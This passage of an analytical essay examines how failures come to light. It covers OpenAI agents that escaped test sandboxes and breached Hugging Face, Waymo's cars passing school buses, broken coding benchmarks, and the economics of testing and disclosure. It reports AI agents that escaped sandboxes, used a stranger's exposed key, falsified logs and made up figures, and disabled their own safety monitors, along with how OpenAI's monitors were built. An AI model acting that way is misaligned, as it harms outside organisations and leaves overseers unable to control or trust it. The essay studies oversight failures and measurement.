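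OpenAI later searched records of millions of past runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. A developer that counted only the total would have missed this rise, much as the total of 158 failures hid the effect of conversation length.

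According to OpenAI, the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the test is an easy one because OpenAI had studied this incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that was unknown when OpenAI built the monitor.

It is less clear whether the records were entirely accurate. METR found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different logs. METR also had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and it says they were often unreliable. But even in an incomplete or imperfect record, one genuine message from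 one agent to another would have been enough to show that the agents weren't isolated.

### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff and security tools had been detecting signs of trouble for weeks. METR didn't examine how the company responded, so this part of the history relies on OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and tests continued |
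| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After the shared service failed, responders found an administrator-level break-in | Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
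| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two compared findings |

The agents were supposed to be doing a hacking test, where activity that looks like hacking is normal. This makes the response on 27 June easier to understand, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff reasoned this way.

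Each warning might have looked minor to someone who saw only that one. In a hypothetical example, the person on duty initially puts the probability that isolation has failed for many agents at once at 1 in 1,000. An agent reaching the internet is 20 times as likely if this has happened as if it hasn't, since a single wrong setting could also explain it. A security alert during a hacking test is only twice as likely, because such tests often set off alerts. An administrator account that nobody remembers creating is 50 times as likely. Someone who sees only one of these signs should raise the probability to about 2%, 0.2% or 5%, respectively. Someone who sees all three should raise it to about 67%, if the signs are independent.

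At OpenAI, different people seem to have seen different signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one team had seen agents using a message board in May and responders had traced an alert to it in June, but the leaders responsible for the 5 July response didn't know about the board or why it mattered.

Those leaders' teams took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, fixed the known weaknesses and told the supplier about a flaw in its software. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. But the teams still assumed that the service's users were isolated agents that would stay within bounds. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

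### How Hugging Face found out first

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Dubach writes in a blog post that the agents' access ended on 13 July. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they were running on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

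When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI had the agents' records but thought it might be a victim itself.

OpenAI discovered its agents' connection to the attack on Hugging Face incidentally, while investigating a monitoring tool's 19 July alert about their activity on OpenAI's own systems. That activity hadn't contributed to the attack, and at first nothing suggested a link. The investigation turned up Hugging Face credentials, but by the time OpenAI called to warn the company, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

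OpenAI changed its belief about its agents on 20 July, nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems and about eight weeks after one of OpenAI's teams first saw them on the internet. OpenAI might have learned the truth without Hugging Face's announcement, since it would still have found the credentials and called Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's evidence let it confirm the link to its agents the same day.

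Hugging Face also had an easier job noticing the problem, because its servers were running code that nobody at the company had started, and its staff did not already believe that the agents were safely isolated.

### How long other incidents took to emerge

Other developers have since reported their own incidents. The table gives up to four dates for each incident. A dash marks a date missing from the table, and the developer may still have taken that step.

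| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | 10 September | – |
| Three breaches (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | – | – | 30 July |
| Gemini test (Google) | May 2026 | – | – | Confirmed in September |
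| File uploaded to support a citation (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | – | 16 September |
| Files shared over the public internet (OpenAI) | April 2026 | – | – | 16 September |
| Results posted on GitHub (OpenAI) | By about 11 May 2026 | Soon afterwards | – | 20 July |

The Hugging Face case had the shortest time from event to disclosure, and it was the only one in which the victim had already gone public. In the Medicare case, the developer took at least a month to find out and at least ten more days to tell the Australian government. A victim that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to discover it and disclose it.

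The order of the dates suggests that the Hugging Face incident prompted other companies to review their records. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The company did not disclose them until nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In the following weeks, Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

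Another explanation for this order is that a company might have known about a breach for months and found it easier to admit once a competitor had admitted something worse. Telling the two explanations apart requires the date of discovery, not just the date of public disclosure. If Anthropic found its breaches in late July, somebody probably went looking because of Hugging Face. If it found them in April, it waited months to tell people. The Medicare dates fit a late discovery better, because the developer didn't learn of a June incident until August.

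OpenAI had found some of its own old incidents before Hugging Face. In one, a model gave a correct answer about lakes but couldn't provide a web page as a source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet to cite instead. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 25 May 2026. This appears to be the same incident that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it.

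On the same day, OpenAI discovered that a model had used someone's exposed access key without permission and then made up the figures it was supposed to find. Two unrelated discoveries on one day suggest that staff were searching old records, and no incident at another company had prompted them to do so. By the end of May, people at OpenAI knew of models that had uploaded files, used a stranger's key and reached the internet without permission. The company still ran the ExploitGym tests in July on the assumption that its sandboxes would contain the models.

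A developer can also notice an incident and treat it as a familiar problem. OpenAI agents had written to outside websites, including a wiki, and the company didn't announce this at the time. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had regarded the wiki activity as another instance of misbehaviour it had already described in its research. Such behaviour is usually called misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. That category may well have been right, but it covers both an agent that breaks a rule inside the company and one that writes to a stranger's website, which makes it easy to miss that the consequences are very different.

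### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI corrected much the same assumption faster in another part of the company. In the spring of 2026, a few staff were using an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had become known for disproving a famous conjecture in geometry. During one job, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

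Staff quickly closed the post, though several outsiders had already used the method in their own work. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI stopped using the model internally. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that evaluates a whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access.

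All five steps from event to correction worked here, most likely because people were waiting for the model's results and could see when it had done something else with them. The post was also public, which made it hard to miss. In the ExploitGym tests, by contrast, tens of thousands of agents were working at once, and their final scores wouldn't have shown which systems they had reached.

The evidence that the new safeguards worked is fairly thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving numbers, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before and that everything they missed was of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, but other people might have rated it as more severe.

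OpenAI also reports no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. Those weeks began in June or very early July. The company was therefore already monitoring one persistent model's whole sessions for signs of escape when another persistent model started its ExploitGym tasks without such a monitor. Staff had revised their belief about a particular model in a particular use. The article describing this success came out on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its other agents to Hugging Face.

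Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it happened. Meanwhile, the company publicly celebrated the same model's mathematics. An earlier announcement could have given other developers a reason to check their sandboxes in May.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. The monitors check for behaviour such as deception, cheating and attempts to get around security, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying result. The most serious alerts reach someone at any hour.

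OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. If the monitor had rated the activity as serious, they would have needed a good reason to let it continue under the new rule.

Such a rule works only if people keep following it. If a monitor checked 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raised a serious alert in one of every 10,000, staff would get ten false alarms a day and might soon learn to dismiss them within the half hour. OpenAI had to make a similar trade-off with the long-running model. It made the first safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions.

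Monitoring also requires models to keep producing reasoning and records that a monitor can use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found in December that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

On 16 September OpenAI began publishing regular reports of misalignment, starting with six cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* lets any employee propose a case. Safety staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish it. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited to report several cases together (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

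OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that complex cases have no fixed timetable and that the Hugging Face incident would have counted as complex. These targets are voluntary, and OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report even that incident.

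Faster publication would shorten only part of the delay. If the file upload happened in October 2025, it became public about eleven months later, and OpenAI didn't know about it for about the first seven months. The reports are still useful to other developers, who can search their own records for the same behaviour. OpenAI warns against using them to judge how often misalignment happens, since they describe individual cases.

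### Whether later incidents came to light sooner

Two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs on 3 and 6 October, and OpenAI published its report on 20 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The report came 17 days after the first incident and 14 days after the second, whereas agents' file sharing in April was publicly reported about five months later.

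This looks like a big improvement, but both incidents happened in coding work, which OpenAI was already monitoring before July. They offer little evidence about whether OpenAI would now notice an escape from a research test sooner.

A comparison this early is also biased, because the public can't yet know about incidents that developers are slow to find. Suppose ten incidents happen in October 2025 and ten more in October 2026. In each year, five are found and made public after two weeks and five after seven months. In December 2026, the average known delay would be nearly four months for the first year and two weeks for the second, although incidents were found no faster. A fairer comparison could count how many incidents became public within a month in each year, or wait until the summer of 2027.

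## Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents because they were running code on its servers. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses let the school district notice mistakes by driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, since children may be crossing the road. Every bus in the district has cameras to catch drivers who don't stop, and the footage goes automatically to a firm called BusPatrol, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. In autumn 2025 the cameras caught Waymo's cars failing to stop. Waymo installed a fix and believed it had worked, but the cameras kept catching its cars doing the same thing.

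### A fault that came with an update

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. From then on, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

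The first case that Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September, and the company found it through its own monitoring. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the rate of such events identified the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October not to wait for its next regular release, and installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. All five steps, from event to changed practice, took eight weeks.

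Pressure from outside Waymo may have sped this up. Waymo had been receiving traffic citations for the behaviour since 25 September. On 17 October NHTSA opened an inquiry after a news report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judges it likely that similar incidents had happened before. The recall filing doesn't show whether Waymo's engineers started their analysis before or after the inquiry began.

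### Two accounts of one fix

| Date | Waymo's account | The district's or regulator's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November 2025 | The fix has been on every car for three days | 19 violations since August, the latest on 14 November |
| 5 December 2025 | The cars now handle these situations better than human drivers do | 20 violations, including one on 1 December |
| Mid-January 2026 | "Material improvement" since the update | 24 violations |
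| November 2026 | No citations since March | Most of the incidents that NHTSA counted came after the fix |

Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports the 19 violations. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* adds that the district wanted Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day until it had fixed the problem. The district was right to be worried, but these violations couldn't show that the fix had failed, because the last one happened three days before Waymo finished installing it.

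The violation on 1 December was better evidence. According to a Reuters report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the district said the violation indicated that the changes "did not resolve the issue". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo still declined to suspend service and said it believed the fix was sufficient.

On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defects investigation asked Waymo whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall didn't change anything on the cars, since it formally covered the software that Waymo had installed in November. The district complained of violations "even after the November software update and December software recall" (quoted in School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally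 pass school buses*), but the update and the recall were the same fix.

The fix may still have helped. The district recorded 19 violations in the 12 weeks or so to 14 November, about 1.5 a week, and five more in roughly eight weeks after the rollout, about 0.6 a week. But those eight weeks included Thanksgiving and Christmas. If the buses were off the road for three of them, the later rate was about 0.9 a week. Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo had also expanded its service area in Austin, which would tend to increase violations even if each car had become safer. The cars could therefore have improved, as Waymo said, even though the district was right that they were still breaking the law.

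### What the logs and the bus cameras could show

Unlike the district's footage, Waymo's logs could in principle show how often a car met a stopped bus and waited correctly, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many of these encounters there had been, how it had first learned of each incident, and how it monitored whether its cars obeyed school bus signals. Waymo doesn't appear to have published its answers.

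The logs are less useful when the company's system has misjudged the scene. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). If Waymo looked for violations only in encounters that its system had labelled as stopped buses, it would have missed this one, but the bus's cameras didn't depend on the car's label or the worker's answer.

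This violation also had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. Cars had been driving on because they seemed to be blocking a bus, and the November software was meant to stop that. It couldn't prevent a person from giving the wrong answer. Waymo may have had good evidence that it had removed the original fault, but it needed separate evidence for the broader belief that its cars now stayed stopped for school buses.

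Earlier signs had pointed to other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The district had filmed 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven weren't among the 12. Some of those may have involved the same fault without leading to a citation. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that some happened before the August release. To judge whether the fix would end the violations, an engineer could have sorted all the known ones by cause and counted those that the fix didn't address.

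The bus cameras had weaknesses too. They covered one district, and a count of violations leaves out the Waymo cars that stopped. The district also learned of three of the 19 violations only after 18 November, at least four days after they happened. The best measurement would have combined the two sources, using the cameras to find violations and Waymo's logs to count encounters with the same buses.

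### How many clean encounters a fix needs

A few days without a violation would prove little. If a car fails in a share p of its encounters with stopped buses, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

After n encounters without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters drops to 5% when the failure rate is about 3/n, as the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 encounters without a failure, we can say only that the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

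A 1% failure rate is far too high for school buses. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars had "thousands" of school bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If 3,000 encounters a week were with stopped buses, that rate would mean 30 violations a week.

Suppose the cars had been committing three violations a week before the fix, or one in 1,000 encounters. One week without violations would be just enough to show that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by 90% would take ten such weeks, and longer if there were any violations.

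| Encounters after the fix | Violations | With 95% confidence, the rate is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 | about 1 in 6,300 |
| 30,000 | 5 | about 1 in 2,900 |

On these invented figures, Waymo couldn't have known by 5 December that it had cut violations by 90%, because it had finished installing the fix less than three weeks earlier. It might have known that the cars were doing better than before.

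Staged tests are usually much too small to establish that failures are rare. Waymo brought two cars to a car park for four hours of tests with seven school buses, according to a trade article filed with the Oregon Legislature. If each car had met a bus every two minutes, there would have been 240 encounters, and even a perfect result would only have put the failure rate below 1.25%. The official who provided the buses said that "another two or three violations" followed. Such a test may well still help engineers learn how different buses' lights appear to the cars' sensors.

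The rule also assumes that the clean encounters resemble the ones where the car might fail. If violations happen only when a car approaches from a side street, as in Atlanta, and one encounter in 50 is of that kind, then only 600 of 30,000 clean encounters are relevant. Those 600 support only the claim that the failure rate in that situation is below 0.5%, rather than one in 10,000. Missed violations weaken the evidence further, since a monitor that catches half of them needs twice as many clean encounters to support the same claim.

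Finally, the software has to stay the same. A million clean encounters in the spring of 2025 would have been weak evidence of how the cars behaved that September, because Waymo released new software in August.

### Why the crash record doesn't settle it

Waymo mainly defended itself by citing its overall safety. It said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Koopman, a safety researcher, points out that Waymo gave much the same figure to a television station that asked about its latest school bus violation.

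The figure could be correct and still not help, because the crash record didn't include these violations. Waymo reported no collisions in any of them, so the record would have looked the same if every car had stopped properly. Anthropic's misrouted requests were a different problem, a rare fault that disappeared into a large average.

The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that passing the buses was safe. By the rule of three, 24 violations without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one in eight such violations would cause a collision. Waymo argued in its filing that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is probably true in most cases, but a car can detect someone and still hit them. On 23 January a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near her school. According to Blad, Waymo said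 the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries.

A comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass stopped buses would be more relevant. Waymo's safety chief said that human drivers in Austin were committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Over a 180-day school year, 10,000 violations is about 56 a day, while Waymo's 19 by mid-November came to about one every three school days. Its cars would therefore have matched human drivers if they made up about 0.6% of the traffic meeting stopped buses, and done better if their share was larger. Waymo presumably knows roughly what that share was.

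But a car can be safer than a human driver and still have an unfixed fault. A company that judges a fix by whether its cars are safer than human drivers may stop looking for the fault's remaining causes too early.

### Nearly a year after the fix

At a Senate hearing in early 2026, Waymo's safety chief said the company was reviewing each school bus incident and had already added some further fixes, The Verge Today reported. By then, Waymo evidently no longer considered the November update a complete fix. Another of its cars passed a bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

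On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. The review isn't a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. NHTSA may also have counted incidents over many more months after the fix than before it, so a majority after the fix doesn't mean that the cars got worse.

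Still, a majority of violations happening after the fix is hard to reconcile with the district's count of 19 before the fix was complete and only five in the two months after. If NHTSA included all 19, it must know of at least 20 later ones. Most of those would have happened after mid-January or outside Austin, or been missed by the district's cameras.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Not every violation leads to a citation, and the first case that Waymo linked to the August release didn't. But the claim could be strong evidence if Waymo published the number of encounters. There were about 20 school weeks between late March and early November, so 3,000 encounters a week would make 60,000 in total. If every violation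 led to a citation, having none would put the violation rate below one in 20,000. If only a tenth of those encounters involved buses with cameras, and violations elsewhere led to no citations, the lack of citations would show only that the rate was below one in 2,000.

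## Who gains from measuring the right thing

Waymo could use its logs to calculate how often its cars meet a stopped school bus, and publishing that number would do a lot to settle whether the fix worked. Waymo would benefit if the failure rate were tiny, but a bad rate would mostly help the regulator. People can overlook a number because they think it's irrelevant, or use motivated reasoning to explain it away. They can also know which number would test their belief but have no reason to compute it, because nobody would get credit for the work or because the answer might hurt them.

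### When only one of two tasks pays

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about teachers. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, supporters expect them to work harder. Critics expect them to neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and good writing. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography classes the answers.)

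In the economists' model, a worker divides her effort t among several tasks. Her effort costs her C(t) and brings her employer B(t). The employer can't see the effort itself, only noisy measurements of what it produces, and pays her a fixed sum plus a bonus rate α on each measurement. The best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where r is how much she dislikes risk and Σ describes the errors in the measurements. The last term is the price of tying pay to noisy measurements, since she needs compensation for the chance that bad luck will cut her pay. The employer also has to allow for the fact that she will choose whatever division of effort suits her under the contract.

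Suppose an engineer finds all tasks equally tiring, so that only her total effort matters to her. She will then spend time on two tasks only if an extra hour pays the same on both. If nobody can measure the second task, its measurement error is effectively infinite and the employer can't afford any bonus on it. She will then put all her effort into the first task if it carries any bonus. An employer that needs both tasks done may therefore do best to pay no bonus, even if it can measure the first task well. This assumes people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is plausible for salaried engineers.

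For example, an engineer at an AI company can spend her 40-hour week raising the model's score on a benchmark or reading transcripts for behaviour that her colleagues believe doesn't happen. An hour on the benchmark adds $50 to her expected bonus, while an hour of reading adds nothing because nobody knows how to score it, so she spends all 40 hours on the benchmark. If the company starts paying her for each transcript she reads, she will read faster and notice less.

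The company is in a similar position with its customers and investors, who can compare benchmark scores on launch day but seldom see how often a model does something its developer thinks it doesn't do. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies towards quick releases and top scores on existing benchmarks and product metrics, and away from understanding how their systems behave over time. They don't measure this effect, but OpenAI's experience with user approval in 2025 fits their argument well.

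### Two coding tests that stopped measuring coding

When people put a lot of effort into a benchmark, they need to know whether its score still measures what they think it does. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 problems from an older test and removing the bad ones. Developers then regularly quoted their scores when they launched models, and OpenAI also used the benchmark to track how capable, and therefore how dangerous, its models were becoming.

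In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this reflected the limits of the models or flaws in the test. It had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

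They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the task description. One task was to change how a program draws diagrams, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

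The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems its model struggled with. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that always wrote correct code but couldn't guess hidden requirements would therefore score about 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%.

Some models could apparently do better than guess because they had already seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned which version of the software had introduced a parameter, and it could have learned this only from the project's later history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. The assumption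 that a higher score meant a model was better at programming was reasonable in August 2024, but by 2026 a higher score could also mean that the model had seen more of the answers.

The choice of which problems to check also mattered. An audit that checks only the problems a model fails will mostly find tests that reject good code, which make models look worse than they are. It will mostly miss tests that accept bad code, because models pass those. A developer that wants high scores gains more from finding tests that reject good code. But OpenAI also published the evidence of memorised answers, which counted against its own scores.

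OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the whole test were broken.

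A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. So at least 56 passes by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers', must have come on broken tasks. The model may have remembered the answer, guessed the hidden requirement or benefited from a lenient test. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1%, so the automated part of the audit was weakest at finding the errors that inflate scores.

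The ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a check of the whole set found between 15% and 24% of the cases unsolvable, and that the maintainers did not reply when told. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older test "Flawed".

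Checking a benchmark takes a lot of work, and other developers can use the result without doing any of it. The engineers' review of SWE-bench Pro alone took at least 1,430 judgements (286 tasks, five engineers each). OpenAI's rivals could read the findings the same day, and the main immediate effect for any developer near the top was to make its own score less impressive. It's easier to give up a test once the leading models score about 80% and it no longer separates them well. OpenAI also points out that better models have made such audits much cheaper, which may do more to encourage future audits than public spirit will.

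### When a developer is better off not knowing

Although a fault in a benchmark makes its scores less useful, a developer can have more reason to avoid finding faults in its product, because they may oblige it to spend money.

In a hypothetical example, a developer could spend $1 million to measure how its chatbot behaves in long conversations, with a 20% chance of finding a fault. Fixing and disclosing the fault would cost $20 million, and leaving it alone would do $50 million of harm. The developer would bear only part of that harm, through losses such as lawsuits and lost customers, while users and other people would bear the rest.

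If the developer doesn't measure, it expects to lose 20% of its share of the $50 million. If it measures and fixes whatever it finds, it expects to pay 20% of $20 million, plus $1 million for the measurement.

| Developer's share of the harm | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking and fixing | Result of looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $3.0m | $5.0m | Loses $2.0m |
| 45% | $4.5m | $5.0m | Loses $0.5m |
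| 80% | $8.0m | $5.0m | Gains $3.0m |
| 100% | $10.0m | $5.0m | Gains $5.0m |

Measuring is worth $5 million to society as a whole (bottom row). The developer that bears 80% gains $4 million before the cost of measuring and $3 million after it. The developer that bears 30% would be better off not knowing, even if measuring were free. If it found the fault, it would rather leave it, because a fix would cost $20 million and save the developer only $15 million. The $1 million spent on measuring would then be wasted. Cheaper monitoring tools won't change this developer's decision, but they could persuade the one that bears 45% to measure. It would want to fix a fault it knew about but doesn't think checking is worth $1 million.

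An outdated assumption can stop even a developer with good incentives from measuring. Suppose the developer that bears 80% of the loss thinks the chance of a fault is 2%, because it tested an earlier version thoroughly. It then expects measurement to save it only $400,000, so it doesn't spend the $1 million that measurement costs. It would measure only if it thought the chance was above 5%.

Courts can discourage developers from looking for faults by punishing only those who knew about them. Suppose a fault causes $10 million of harm and costs $5 million to fix. A developer pays 30% of the harm if it didn't know about the fault, and 60% if it knew and did nothing. If it looks and finds the fault, it will pay $5 million for the fix to avoid paying $6 million for the harm. If it doesn't look, it pays only $3 million. But if the court also applies the 60% share to a developer that should have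 looked, not looking costs $6 million, and the developer looks.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The $20 million includes the cost of disclosure. Suppose that is $8 million, so a quiet fix would cost $12 million. A developer that bears 40% of the harm then expects to lose $4 million if it doesn't look, $3.4 million if it looks and fixes quietly, and $5 million if it also discloses, so it will look only if it can keep the result to itself.

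The economists Matthews and Postlewaite described this effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). They argue that sellers who are free to withhold the results will test their products and disclose what they find, and that only a duty to disclose can lead them not to test.

Suppose that half of all products are worth $100 and half $60, and that a seller can find out which kind it has for $5. If the law requires sellers to disclose any test result, buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay the average value, $80. A seller that tests would get either $100 or $60, which also averages $80, so it does better by not testing and saving the $5.

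Now suppose sellers may keep quiet. If buyers still paid silent sellers $80, each seller would test its product, publish a good result and hide a bad one, and get $90 on average. Buyers would realise that many silent sellers were hiding bad results, and would keep lowering their offers to silent sellers until they reached $60. A seller that didn't test would then get $60, while one that did would get $80 on average, minus the $5 for the test. So all sellers test, and buyers learn which products are good.

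This argument depends on buyers who know that a test exists and assume the worst when they see no result. Few chatbot users do that. They may not know that anyone can measure how well a chatbot's safeguards hold up after 200 messages, and they don't seem to infer anything from the rates that a system card omits. A developer can therefore stay silent without being punished, which gives it much less reason to test than the theory predicts.

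The test in the example also did nothing except move money between buyers and sellers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes this kind of information from information that makes something more valuable, such as the discovery of a fault that the owner can repair. When people can keep results to themselves, they spend too much on acquiring information. Shavell concludes that sellers should have to disclose what they learn, and that only buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. A mining company, for instance, has little reason to search for ore if it must tell the landowner what it found before making an offer.

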